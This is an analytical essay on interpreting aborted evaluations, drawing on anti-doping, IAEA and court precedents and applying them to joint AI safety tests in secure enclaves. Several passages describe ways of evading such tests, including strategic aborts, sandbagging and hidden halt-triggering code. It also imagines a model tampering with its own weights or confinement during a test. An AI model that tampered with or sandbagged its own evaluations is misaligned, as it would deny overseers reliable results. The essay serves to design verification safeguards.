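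All four systems also have someone who can rule on an excuse. The Court of Arbitration for Sport could hear witnesses about what happened at Sun's house and issue a ruling that bound both sides, but the case still took almost three years and a retrial. A dispute over a nuclear or chemical inspection goes to a board of governments, many of which have already chosen a side. Two AI developers that wanted a fair ruling on an aborted test would have to appoint an arbitrator beforehand and agree on what evidence each must preserve.

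The authorities in these fields control something the refuser wants, such as a driving licence, a place in the race or access to American customers. A government could gain similar control over AI developers by requiring a completed evaluation before a company could sell a model. Two rivals with only a private agreement have much less to withhold from each other. The size of the penalty they would need depends on how often tests crash when nobody is cheating.

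It is also harder for a driver or an athlete to leave the system than for a state to leave a treaty. A driver can't opt out of an implied-consent law after police pull them over, and an athlete who leaves the anti-doping Code gives up their career. Of the three, the exporter can leave most easily, because a 250% duty has little effect on a company that can sell its steel elsewhere. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice, and an AI developer might be able to leave an agreement with other developers immediately, unless the agreement says otherwise.

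With a warrant, police can take a blood sample from someone who refuses to give one, but states have no equivalent power over each other. The International Court of Justice condemned Britain for sweeping mines from Albanian waters to secure evidence. But a developer could agree in advance that a test will finish and release its result even if the developer later changes its mind, provided someone else controls the machine.

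Equal penalties are easiest to defend when an innocent person has no good reason to refuse. A sober driver who takes a breath test reveals only the result. An innocent state that admits inspectors may expose its defences, and an innocent AI developer may risk its model's weights. A penalty harsh enough to stop the guilty from refusing would also force these innocent parties to choose between punishment and such losses. The drug inspectors' exceptions for gowns and photographs reduce that problem in factories. Managed access and secure enclaves would have to do the same for weapons sites and AI models before equal penalties could be fair there.

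## How can an honest crash be told from a deliberate one?

On 23 June 2021 an apparent attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, in Iran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel and took down the four IAEA cameras inside. Iran had been keeping the cameras' recordings, under an arrangement to hand them over to the IAEA only if the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force.

Inspectors did not see the cameras for ten weeks. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that Iran did not answer requests in July and August, then showed inspectors the cameras on 4 September. One was destroyed, one was severely damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage devices from three of them and sealed them. The destroyed camera's storage device and recording unit were missing from the remnants.

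The wreckage made it fairly clear that one camera had been violently damaged, but not what had happened to its recording. An unnamed official of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the sabotage had destroyed the storage device too, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's head, doubted this and said, "It's very strange that it disappears," Business Recorder reported. An attack could have destroyed the device, but in ten weeks somebody could also have removed it, perhaps to hide how many parts the workshop had made or to use it as evidence in Iran's own investigation. An inspection the morning after the damage might have shown which had happened.

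Iran's conduct afterwards is easier to judge. On 12 September it agreed that inspectors could service the Agency's equipment, but the IAEA reported that Iran turned them away from Karaj two weeks later. In October, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, Iran said it had no legal obligation to let inspectors replace the cameras and was investigating whether "terrorists" had used them in the attack. New cameras went in only at the end of December. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson 2022) notes that by then Iran had reportedly restarted the workshop and made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. Sabotage could explain the lost recording, but not why Iran ran the workshop for months without cameras.

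### Asking about intent

EDRM's *Rule 37* sets out the rule American federal courts apply when a party loses electronic records. Under part (e), in force since December 2015, a judge first asks whether the party should have kept the record, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether anyone can restore or replace it. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the judge takes no further action under part (e). If no copy exists and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. The judge may draw an adverse inference only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the record.

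The committee that drafted the rule explained that even gross carelessness does not logically support an adverse inference. A careless company loses records that would have helped it as well as records that would have hurt it, so the likelihood ratio of a careless loss is about 1. The rule does not apply if a flood, a failed cloud service or a malicious attack destroys records that a party had taken reasonable steps to keep.

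The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) shows how much proof this requires. Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, over his arrest. One officer had used a taser on him twice, and testified that each use generates a video but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend said she had seen another officer with a USB drive and heard that officer say it showed everything the police did and nothing Hoffer did. The trial judge still refused to tell the jury that it could infer the video was unfavourable to the police. The taser's log showed only one eight-second use during the arrest, so the judge was not sure a first video had ever existed. The officers had also never hidden that the taser was used twice.

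The appeals court agreed, holding that intent need only be shown to be more likely than not, but that losing a record negligently, or even knowingly, is not enough. This protects parties that have honest crashes, but it also helps a careful cheat, because the party that lost the record usually controls most of the evidence about its own intent.

At Karaj, a judge applying the rule would probably not have found intent from the wreckage alone. The Agency instead looked for substitutes, which is similar to the rule's earlier step. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) says that the Agency could never recover a full record of Iran's production of the parts, but could still check Iran's declarations against the surviving footage and everything else it knew.

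### Counting

Another approach is to count incidents regardless of intent. Leading athletes must tell testers where to find them. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), any combination of three missed tests or failures to file that information within twelve months is a violation, and testers do not have to show that the athlete was hiding.

The length of the window is a policy choice, and it was 18 months until 2015 (Greene 2015, *A short guide to the changes under the World Anti-Doping Code 2015*). If an honest athlete has such a mishap once every two years on average, the chance of three is about 4% in a given 18 months and 1.4% in a given 12 months.

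The same method works for crashes. Suppose an honest developer has ten test runs, each with a 5% chance of crashing independently of the others. The chance of no crashes is 59.87%, of exactly one 31.51% and of exactly two 7.46%, which leaves about 1.2% for three or more. The chance of three or more is very sensitive to the crash rate.

| Honest crash rate | Chance of three or more crashes in ten runs |
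|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 32% |

The 1.2% is the chance that an honest developer reaches three crashes. The chance that a developer with three crashes is honest also depends on how often cheats reach three. If a cheat's runs stop 40% of the time, by accident or on purpose, the cheat reaches three in 83% of cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 72. A prior suspicion of 5% would then rise to 79%. The single abort in the earlier example, with the same crash rate, had a ratio of 20.

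But a cheat who knows the rule will stop after two aborts. Counting limits strategic aborts without eliminating them, so it works better where one hidden result does little harm. If a single test decides whether a dangerous model goes on sale, even one unpenalized abort is too many.

### How often AI tests crash

Published crash rates are a better starting point than the developer's word. For agent benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, these rates range from under 1% to several percent. In *SkillsBench* (2026), 78 of 9,396 trials (0.8%) ended without a score, 72 of them because a command timed out. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) had no unscored runs in its main evaluation and 11 among the 2,073 runs of its additional experiments. Under its rules, an unscored run does not count as a refusal by the model.

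Anthropic found a much higher rate when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. About 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing environment unrelated to the model, according to a summary by ZenML. Such rates depend partly on how much time and memory the organisers allow. Terminal-Bench's organisers reset those limits for version 4.0 and got fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

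Large jobs crash far more often, because a run that needs every chip stops when one of them fails. If failures are independent and one occurs for every M chip-hours of work, a run on N chips for T hours crashes with probability

c = 1 − e^(−NT/M).

When the crash rate is low, doubling either the number of chips or the length of the run roughly doubles it. *GPUAlert* (2026) cites a study of Meta's clusters in which jobs on 1,024 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, went 7.9 hours on average before the first failure, which makes M about 8,100. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which makes M 50,000. According to *MCCL* (2026), 100,000 network links would produce a failure about every 26 minutes even if each link lasted five years on average.

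| Run | Crash rate if M = 8,100 | Crash rate if M = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs for 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 8 GPUs for 52 hours | 5% | 0.8% |
| 64 GPUs for 24 hours | 17% | 3% |
| 1,024 GPUs for 24 hours | 95% | 39% |

These figures come from training, where the chips work in lockstep. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that whenever one of its 480 GPUs failed, the whole training job had to restart, and that hardware problems occurred almost every week. An evaluation made up of separate questions may lose only one answer when a chip fails. The table is therefore a better guide to a long test that cannot resume than to a typical benchmark.

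One measurement of the crash rate isn't enough either, because the rate can change. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) notes that failure rates in a cluster of 16,000 GPUs can vary sevenfold. If a machine's crash rate rises sevenfold, from 2% to 14%, the chance of at least three crashes in ten runs goes from less than one in a thousand to 15%. Evaluators could get a more trustworthy baseline by running a public model on the same machine in the same week, since nobody has a reason to stop those runs.

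### When one fault causes several crashes

The 1.2% chance of three or more crashes in a batch of ten runs is correct only if the crashes are independent. In practice, runs often share a power supply, a network or a software bug. Suppose one batch in ten lands on faulty equipment and its runs crash 41% of the time, while runs in the other batches crash 1% of the time. The average crash rate is still 5%, but the chance of three or more crashes in a batch rises to 8.5%, about seven times as high.

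*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a run of an automated research system in which 11 of 30 iterations failed, all in a row, before a person intervened. The evaluator couldn't process a larger batch of data within its ten-minute limit. If each iteration had failed independently 5% of the time, eleven or more failures in 30 would happen about once in nine million runs. Anyone relying on the counting test alone would have been almost certain, wrongly, that the failures were deliberate.

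It is better to count faults than crashed runs, so those eleven failures would count as one. Somebody then has to decide which crashes share a cause, and a dishonest developer will say that all of them do. One answer is to pause after the second crash and find the fault before starting a third run. This delays an honest developer a little and stops a dishonest one from repeatedly blaming the same fault.

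### Running the test again

The simplest response to a crash is to repeat the test. If 5% of runs crash by accident, two in a row will crash once in 400 times, and three in a row once in 8,000. An honest developer with a good model will therefore almost always get its result, and nobody has to decide what the first crash meant.

But a rerun also gives a dishonest developer another chance to pass. Scores vary from run to run, so a model that should fail will sometimes pass. If it passes 30% of the time, and its developer can tell when a run is going to fail, stop it and start again, the model has a 66% chance of passing within three attempts and an 83% chance within five.

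In the earlier example, 24 of 100 tests ended in an abort, 20 of them on models that would have failed. If all 24 developers run the test again without another crash, the four models that would have passed the first time pass now. If 30% of the other 20 also pass by luck, that adds six more. Outsiders then see ten passes after an abort, six of them from models that would have failed the first time.

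Benchmark designers have dealt with a milder version of this problem. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests coding agents, restarts a run from a fresh copy of the same starting state if a network or container fault interrupts it. If the agent has finished and only the grading fails, the evaluators regrade the saved work where they can, so the agent doesn't get a second attempt. An agent that simply runs out of time is counted as having failed.

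*InfraBench* (2026), which has agents repair and run computer systems, treats failures differently depending on whether the agent has started work. If setup fails before then, evaluators repeat it without recording a score. Once the agent is working, whatever happens counts, so it "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If it does so much damage that the grading software can't run, it scores zero.

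A joint evaluation could borrow from both. If the crash came before the first question, the evaluators would allow a rerun without penalty, since the developer would have learned nothing yet about how the test was going. After a later crash, they would keep every answer already graded and run only the rest. If 80 of 100 questions were finished, the developer would get a second chance at only the other 20. The evaluators would have to replace any of those questions that the developer might have seen, because it could otherwise prepare its model for them.

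Giving zero for an unexplained breakdown is harsher in an inspection than in a benchmark for coding agents, because an inspection may involve a rival who wants the inspected party to fail.

### When the other side causes the crash

Any rule that counts missing evidence against the party holding it gives that party's enemies a reason to destroy the evidence. Iran, for example, said that an enemy had attacked its workshop at Karaj. Suppose this was true and the attacker was Israel. If other governments had presumed that the missing recording showed illegal production, the attack would have made Iran look like a cheat as well as destroying some equipment.

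AI developers would be just as tempted to crash a rival's inspection. In the example with a 5% crash rate, an abort raises outsiders' suspicion of a model from 20% to 83%. A rival that could crash the machine unnoticed would therefore damage a good model's reputation more than most honest criticism could. The rival would gain even more if the penalty for an abort were harsher.

Sabotage also helps developers who are cheating. If rivals crash 10% of the tests on passing models that would otherwise finish, the probability that an aborted test involved a failing model drops from 83% to 63%. A developer with a failing model can then stop its own test and blame a competitor, and it will sometimes be believed.

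A rival that runs the machine could make the other side's model fail without crashing the machine, by holding back memory or time, and the result would look like an honest failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous computing setups. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that timeouts accounted for more than half of failed trials on a later version, and that a 20-point gap between two sets of tools for the same model disappeared with more time. The agreement should therefore set generous memory and time limits before the test.

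To guard against testers' mistakes, the Athletics Integrity Unit reviews how the anti-doping officer carried out the attempt before it records a missed test against the athlete, according to its *2027 World Anti Doping Code FAQs*. An AI agreement could likewise require the operator to account for its own actions before anyone counts a crash against the developer.

### Logs, neutral hosts and fault reports

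Inspectors can often tell from logs what failed and when. GPUs record different numbered codes for a card that has dropped out, a memory error and a broken link between chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) used such records to identify 4,322 jobs that GPU errors had probably ended over two and a half years, by checking how each job exited and whether an error had occurred at about the same time. If a developer blames a dead card but the log has no such error, the developer's explanation is doubtful.

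Logs are much worse at showing why something failed. A card that someone disconnects may leave the same error code as one that breaks, and whoever controls the machine may be able to edit the record. Copying the log to both sides as the test runs makes later editing pointless, but it does not show who cut the power.

Neutral hosting partly closes that gap. If a third party that gains nothing from either result runs the machine, neither the developer nor its rival can simply switch it off, so a sudden stop is more likely to be an innocent fault. Either could still attack the machine from outside or bribe someone who works there. Both sides must also see the host as neutral, which is hard to achieve between rival governments.

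For crashes that nobody can prevent, the parties can agree on a fault report. Before the test, they decide what everyone must preserve after a crash, who will examine it and how soon. An improvised version of this helped end the Karaj dispute. In December 2021 the IAEA agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials analyse a sample camera with inspectors present, which addressed Iran's stated fear that attackers had exploited the cameras. The analysis could not explain what happened to the missing recording, because the sample was a different camera and Iran had held the original evidence since June.

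A deadline would have made the ten-week wait for the cameras a clear procedural breach, whatever caused the explosion. It would also have made the wait more informative. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose an abort leaves outsiders 83% sure of a failing result, and that 90% of developers with honest crashes would hand over the machine within a one-day deadline, but only 30% of those hiding a failure would. Missing the deadline then raises the probability of a failing result to 97%, and meeting it lowers the probability to 63%. A cheating developer that prepares a convincing fault in advance will meet the deadline easily, but it has to prepare the fault before it knows what the examiners will look for.

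## What does an abort reveal in a joint AI evaluation run in a secure enclave?

In August 2026 Google announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing the model's weights and on questions that Google could not read. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report by Trask and colleagues, describes the method. The parties were partners, but two rivals could use the same method. If one rival stopped the test, what outsiders could conclude would depend on who controls the machine and who sees the score first.

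### The 2026 pilot and its forerunner

Two evaluators took part. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used reserve questions from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. MLCommons, the industry association behind the benchmark, had never let any model process these questions. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The enclave ran on a chip in Google's cloud, with software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

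The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer collects the model's weights and the code that runs it, the evaluator collects its questions and scoring code, and the two confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for its attestation, the signed record of the software it is running.
4. Each may upload a mock version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
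5. Each uploads its private files and code, and may redact parts of the code.
6. Each reads the other's code and decides whether to approve it. A signed check shows that the redacted parts use only functions from a list that cannot send data out.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result.

Whoever launches the enclave can also switch it off. The parties choose whether one or both of them will receive the result when they submit their code. Trask and colleagues give no rule for a run that somebody stops. A developer that hosted the enclave could switch it off halfway through, and the procedure would not require it to explain why.

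In the pilot, Google owned both the data centre and the model, so it could have cut the power no matter who had launched the enclave. But it had no score to react to, because AVERI held the keys to the questions and answers, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers. If Google had stopped the run, outsiders would have learned almost nothing from the timing about how Gemini was doing. Only AVERI could have read the answers and then withheld them.

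In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a smaller trial that OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran in 2024. In place of their secrets, the parties used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public set of biology questions. Only the researcher who had started the evaluation received the result. Beers and Toner add that each side could approve or deny every computation, and that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions.

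Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took only 71 seconds of that, about 4%. Serious tests and serious negotiations both take much longer, and in 2026 legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck. A party therefore has plenty of time to leave before anyone has seen a score.

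### What each party knows when it stops

The table follows a developer through the stages of an evaluation. As before, 20% of models would fail, and the developer has a practice test that flags 80% of the models that would fail and 10% of those that would pass. If the test flags its model, the developer stops at the stage shown. In the row where the developer receives the score first, it stops if the model fails. The rates of innocent exits are invented, and they decline because honest disagreements should become rarer once both sides have approved the code.

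| Stage | Who can stop it | What the joint test has told them | Innocent exits | Chance of a failing model if the developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Either side | Nothing | 50% | 29% |
| Code review | Either side | The other's code, apart from redactions | 30% | 37% |
| Loading | Either side, by keeping back its files; the host | Which software is running | 10% | 52% |
| Running | The host | How long the run has lasted | 5% | 58% |
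| Scoring | Whoever judges the answers; the host, if the enclave does the scoring | The judge has seen answers, the developer has not | 5% | 58% |
| Release to the developer first | The developer | The score | 5% | 83% |
| Release to both | Nobody | The score | None | The result is already out |

In the 2026 procedure, the parties upload their files before they approve the code, whereas in 2024 they moved the files only after approval.

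If a developer had no practice test, aborting the run would leave suspicion at 20% in every row before it received the score, even a minute before the end.

The table treats each stage separately, but a developer that expects to fail can choose when to leave. Suppose every developer with a flagged model left during the negotiations. For every 100 models, four that would fail and 72 that would pass would remain, so if a run later stopped, outsiders would see only a 5% chance that its model would have failed. Developers that expected to fail and could switch off the machine would therefore stay and stop the run instead. If enough of them did so, suspicion of late stops would rise again. Outsiders can't treat any one stage as the innocent time to leave, because guilty developers would start leaving then.

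### Developers that have already practised

Isaac and colleagues report that Google tests its models throughout development, so it would seldom enter a joint evaluation without some idea of the outcome. The outcome is especially easy to forecast with AILuminate, because MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. It keeps the official set confidential but gives developers the practice set on request (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*).

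Suppose a model must give fewer than 180 unsafe answers to pass, and it gives 240 on the practice set. If the practice and official sets differ only by random sampling, the official count would fall below 180 about three times in a thousand. A developer with such a good forecast hardly needs the official score to decide whether to abort. Suppose its practice test flags 99% of failing models and 1% of passing ones. If the developer switches off the machine before the first question, outsiders should put the chance that the model would have failed at 81%, almost as high as if the developer had seen the official result before aborting.

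A real forecast would be rougher, because MLCommons keeps the models that grade the answers secret and a developer has to grade its practice answers some other way. If the developer has trained its model on the practice prompts, the model will also do better on them than on reserve questions like those in the pilot. Apart from these problems, the developer can still predict its score on secret questions, even though it can't teach its model the answers.

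When the questions are less familiar, a developer has less reason to leave early, and outsiders learn less if it does. A developer without local tests of its own would have found Singapore's questions hard to predict. The mock questions at step 4 could remove the advantage of unfamiliar questions, because a developer that learns what kind of test is coming can build its own version and withdraw at code review. The evaluator should therefore show the format of its questions in the mock but not their subject.

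A developer that expects a bad result may be able to train the model to underperform instead of leaving, at least in a test for dangerous abilities. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call making evaluations robust to this "a very difficult open problem". The easier it is to cheat inside the test, the less a guilty developer needs to stop it, so an abort becomes weaker evidence of a violation.

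### When the evaluator stops

Evaluators may have their own reasons to stop. In the pilot, AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code. An evaluator whose questions would themselves help someone build a weapon might reasonably have withdrawn at that point, and its withdrawal shouldn't have counted against Gemini. Outsiders could check this explanation by asking whether the evaluator would continue with less sensitive questions.

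A less respectable reason is that the test is poor. The software that grades AILuminate answers often flags safe answers as unsafe, because MLCommons designed it to miss as few unsafe ones as possible. Ghosh and colleagues think much of this problem is offset because the benchmark compares each model with a reference system that is graded with the same false alarms.

It may offset less than they suggest. Suppose the software catches every unsafe answer and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A reference system that gives 1% unsafe answers then appears to give about 3%, and a model that gives 4% appears to give about 6%. The model is four times as bad as the reference, which would earn it the lowest grade, Poor, but it looks only twice as bad and gets a Fair. If an evaluator noticed this after reading the answers and scrapped the result, its decision would be evidence about the test, not the model.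 The evaluator would have an honest reason for the decision but might be too embarrassed to explain it.

If the evaluator is a rival that wants the model to fail, its abort can even count in the developer's favour. Suppose the rival sees the score first and suppresses every pass, and 5% of tests crash regardless of the result. Almost all the missing results then belong to models that passed, and the chance that a model with no result would have failed drops from 20% to about 1%. An independent evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill for access next year might instead have a reason to suppress failing results.

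Outsiders therefore need to know who stopped the test. If the developer and its rival both see the score before anyone else, and either can stop the test anonymously, the developer will suppress fails and the rival will suppress passes. No score gets published, so an abort leaves suspicion at 20%.

### Leaving fewer chances to exploit an abort

Before the run, the evaluator can give the developer a fingerprint of the questions, the scoring code and the pass mark, without revealing them. Anyone can later check that nothing has changed, so the evaluator can't move the pass mark after reading the answers, and the developer can't use a moved pass mark as an excuse for quitting. In AILuminate, four of the five grades depend on how a model compares with a reference system, which MLCommons builds from the two best-scoring small open models. Those models will improve, so the parties should also fix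 the reference system before the run.

The developer should submit a fingerprint of its model as well. Otherwise it could abort the test of one version, submit a safer version and then sell the first. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar rule for AILuminate, under which a company that advertises a result may not change the tested model's weights, instructions or safety features.

None of this strengthens a weak test or makes a developer's private forecast of its result less accurate. A developer can forecast better if it knows the pass mark, which is a reason to keep the mark sealed until the end, though few developers would agree to a mark they can't see.

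Releasing the score to both sides at once guards against the most informative abort, in which a party stops after seeing the score. Cryptographers have terms for this in secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) distinguishes an early abort, before the cheating party learns the output, from a late abort, afterwards. A computation has *fairness* if only early aborts are possible. With fairness, a developer without a practice test in the pass-or-fail example could no longer raise suspicion to 83% by stopping, because it could stop only before learning the score.

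Simultaneous release is difficult because the enclave has to send two messages over a network that the host controls. If the developer is the host, it could delay the evaluator's copy, read its own and then decide whether to let the evaluator's through. The enclave could instead withhold the host's copy until the evaluator confirms that it has the score, but then an evaluator that dislikes the score can refuse to confirm. With only two parties, one ends up with the score while the other waits. They can avoid this by having a neutral third party receive the score and pass it to both, which requires less trust than having that party run the whole test.

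Simultaneous release does not stop developers from leaving early because of practice results, and it does not oblige anyone to publish. *Double Blind Evals* describes a test that ran to the end but does not give Gemini's score.

Using a neutral host prevents either rival from shutting down the run. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, and its organisers noted that either party or an outside provider could host an enclave, since the hardware protects everyone's secrets from the host. However, any host can still end the run. With a neutral host, the parties' last chance to leave should be step 6, so the agreement should make approval final and let the run continue without further consent. A developer could still withhold its approval, but only before the first official question.

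Rival governments would struggle to agree on a host, so Petrie and colleagues instead propose putting a second processor inside each chip's tamper-proof casing to check how the chip is used. Rival governments might trust such a device to report a score accurately. But it can't guarantee that a run will produce a score, because whoever controls the building or its electricity could still shut the device down.

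The remaining precaution is to record who stopped each run, at what stage, why, and what each side had seen by then. Cryptographers say a computation has *identifiable abort* if the other parties learn who was responsible for the abort. The parties to the 2024 trial shared a log of all actions in the project, which would be a good start. Who stopped the run matters more than the reason they give. In the earlier examples, an unexplained abort implies an 83% chance of failure if a developer that had seen the score stopped the test, and about 1% if a hostile evaluator did.

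A log alone would not save the answers, because the chip destroys the key to the enclave's memory when the enclave stops, and whatever is still inside becomes unreadable, even to the host. The agreed code could send out each answer as the model finishes it, encrypted so that only the neutral party can open it. If the developer stopped the test after 80 questions, the neutral party would still have those 80 answers. The developer could lie about why it stopped, but the neutral party could compare the stated reason with how the model had been doing.

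### When the machine stops itself

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could automatically stop a test as soon as a highly capable model tried to alter its own weights or the software confining it, because the fingerprint would no longer match the attestation. Ordinary attestation would not be enough for this. According to *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, the hardware measures the program when it launches, so something would have to keep measuring during the run to catch a later change.

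Nobody would have chosen such a halt, but it could still be strong evidence, since a model's attempt to tamper with its own safety test is a bad result. The strength of the evidence depends on how common false alarms are. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being one that would fail. Suppose also that 10% of models that would fail try to tamper, 0.5% of models that would pass do so, and 1% of runs halt for a harmless reason, such as a corrupted file. A halt then raises the chance that the model would fail from 20% to 65%. If harmless halts affect 10% of runs, the chance rises to only 31%.

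A developer could also turn the automatic halt into a strategic abort without seeing the score. Its code runs inside the enclave, alongside the questions and answers, so the developer could include an instruction that triggers the halt by changing a protected file if the model seems to be doing badly. The evaluator might catch this instruction during code review, but not if it was in a section the evaluator couldn't inspect, and the pilot had such sections.

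Petrie and colleagues want their chips to respond to physical tampering by wiping all secrets, including the key that signs results. They would keep the mechanism self-contained so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This is sensible between rivals, who could otherwise disable the chip anonymously. Whoever houses the chip could still trigger the wipe by hand, and the wipe might destroy the evidence of who did it. For halts inside the software, the log should record which file changed and which side supplied it. If the file was part of the developer's code, the developer should have to explain the change before anyone runs the test again.

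## Would a rule against the party that stops deter strategic withdrawal between AI rivals?

Whoever controls the building where a test runs can always cut the power, so an agreement between AI rivals also has to make stopping the test worse for that party than letting it finish. The size of the penalty needed depends partly on what outsiders already infer from an aborted test.

### How large the penalty has to be

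Suppose a developer sees that its model has failed a joint test before anyone else does. If it lets the test finish, everybody learns about the failure, which costs the developer F in lost sales, delays and trouble with regulators. If it stops the test, it pays a fixed penalty, R, and outsiders put the chance that the model failed at q. Assume that suspicion does damage in proportion, so that being thought 50% likely to have failed costs half of F. Stopping then costs R + qF, and the developer stops when that is less than F, or

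R < (1 − q)F.

As in the earlier examples, 20% of models would fail and 5% of tests crash by accident. If an abort carries no penalty, every developer with a failing score stops, and outsiders are 83% sure that an aborted test involved a failing model. A developer that stops then loses 0.83F, less than the F it would lose by failing, so suspicion alone deters nobody, and adding a penalty below 0.17F doesn't change that.

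A larger penalty has two opposing effects. It deters some developers from stopping on purpose. But genuine crashes then make up a larger share of the aborts, so outsiders become less suspicious of a developer that stops, which makes stopping more attractive again.

If R = 0.5F, a failing developer is equally well off stopping or finishing when q is 50%, which happens when half of all aborts come from failing models. In 100 tests, four passing models crash, so four tests of failing models must also end in an abort. One of those is a crash and the other three are deliberate. This means about 16% of the 19 failing developers whose tests did not crash on their own would stop, down from all of them. If more than three stopped, suspicion would make stopping worse than finishing, and some would finish instead.

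Deterring everyone takes a penalty of R = 0.8F. If nobody stops on purpose, every abort is an accident, and accidents are equally likely for good and bad models. Outsiders should then give a model with an aborted test a 20% chance of being a failing one, the same as any other model. A developer who stopped on purpose would lose only 0.2F through suspicion, so the penalty has to make up the other 0.8F.

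| Fixed penalty (R) | Chance that an aborted test involved a failing model (q) | Failing developers that stop on purpose | Total cost of an accidental crash to the developer of a good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | All | 0.83F |
| 0.3F | 70% | 44% | F |
| 0.5F | 50% | 16% | F |
| 0.7F | 30% | 4% | F |
| 0.8F | 20% | None | F |
| F | 20% | None | 1.2F |

Developers of good models have little reason to oppose a penalty of up to 0.8F. They already lose 0.83F from a crash when there is no penalty, because outsiders take it as evidence of a violation. Raising the penalty from 0.3F to 0.8F doesn't add to their total loss, because the loss from suspicion falls by as much as the penalty rises.

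An agreement could get the same result more simply by counting every abort as a failure, so that a developer that stops a test loses exactly F. A developer with a good model then loses 0.05F per test on average, compared with 0.04F when there is no rule. If the agreement allows one rerun, only two crashes in a row count as a failure, and the average loss falls to 0.0025F.

That last figure holds only if crashes are independent. If a first crash makes a second one 30% likely, because the machine has an undetected fault, the loss is 0.015F. A rerun also lets a failing developer stop once without penalty, so the evaluators should keep the answers they have already graded.

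The penalty needed to deter everyone is the same at any crash rate, but a smaller penalty deters many more developers when machines rarely crash. With R = 0.5F, 3% of failing developers stop if 1% of tests crash, compared with 75% if 20% crash.

A penalty of 0.8F works even if outsiders reason badly and learn nothing from an abort. They still think the model is 20% likely to be a failing one, so the developer gains nothing by stopping.

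Developers that have not seen the score are easier to deter. Suppose a developer knows only that its model did badly on the practice test described earlier, so the model has a 67% chance of failing. Its expected loss from finishing is 0.67F, and a penalty of 0.47F is enough to deter it from stopping. A developer with no forecast gains nothing by stopping, even without a penalty. Releasing the score to both sides at once therefore reduces the penalty the agreement needs.

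These fractions can still amount to large sums. If failing would cost a company $1 billion, the penalty for a developer that has seen its score has to be $800 million. A rival would struggle to collect that afterwards, so both companies would have to deposit the money with a neutral third party before the test. They could also make failure cheaper, for example by giving a failing developer time to fix its model and retake the test before anyone publishes a result. Halving F this way would halve the deposit, but the public would learn about a dangerous model later.

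### Other ways to avoid a bad result

A developer that expects to fail an inspection may never join the agreement. A company that has signed nothing has no duty to give inspectors access, so staying out is neither a refusal nor a breach of procedure, though it can still be evidence about the model.

Suppose every abort counts as a failure, and 100 developers have each run the practice test. It flags 24 models, 16 of which would fail the official test. A flagged developer loses 0.68F on average by joining, and an unflagged one loses 0.10F. If only the flagged developers stay out, outsiders will think each of them is 67% likely to have a failing model. A flagged developer then loses 0.67F by staying out, almost as much as by joining, so even a small benefit from joining would persuade it to join.

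If 30% of the unflagged developers also stay out to protect their secrets, suspicion of those outside falls to 37%. A flagged developer then saves about 0.32F by staying out, so the benefits of joining would have to be worth at least that much to it. Innocent developers that stay out make guilty ones harder to identify, just as accidental crashes do with strategic aborts.

Staying out of joint evaluations is informative when joining is safe and valuable enough that most innocent developers do it. It is much less informative while these evaluations are rare and most companies have never been invited. A developer gives outsiders more reason for suspicion if it has joined every earlier round and drops out just before its newest model is tested.

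Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed making the benefit of joining very large. Only companies that accept government oversight could accumulate the advanced chips needed to train the largest models, and only countries with certified regulation could import them. The threat to withhold chips is credible because, as Belfield points out, many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies. It would have less effect on a country that can make good chips itself, and almost none on a government that controls the supply.

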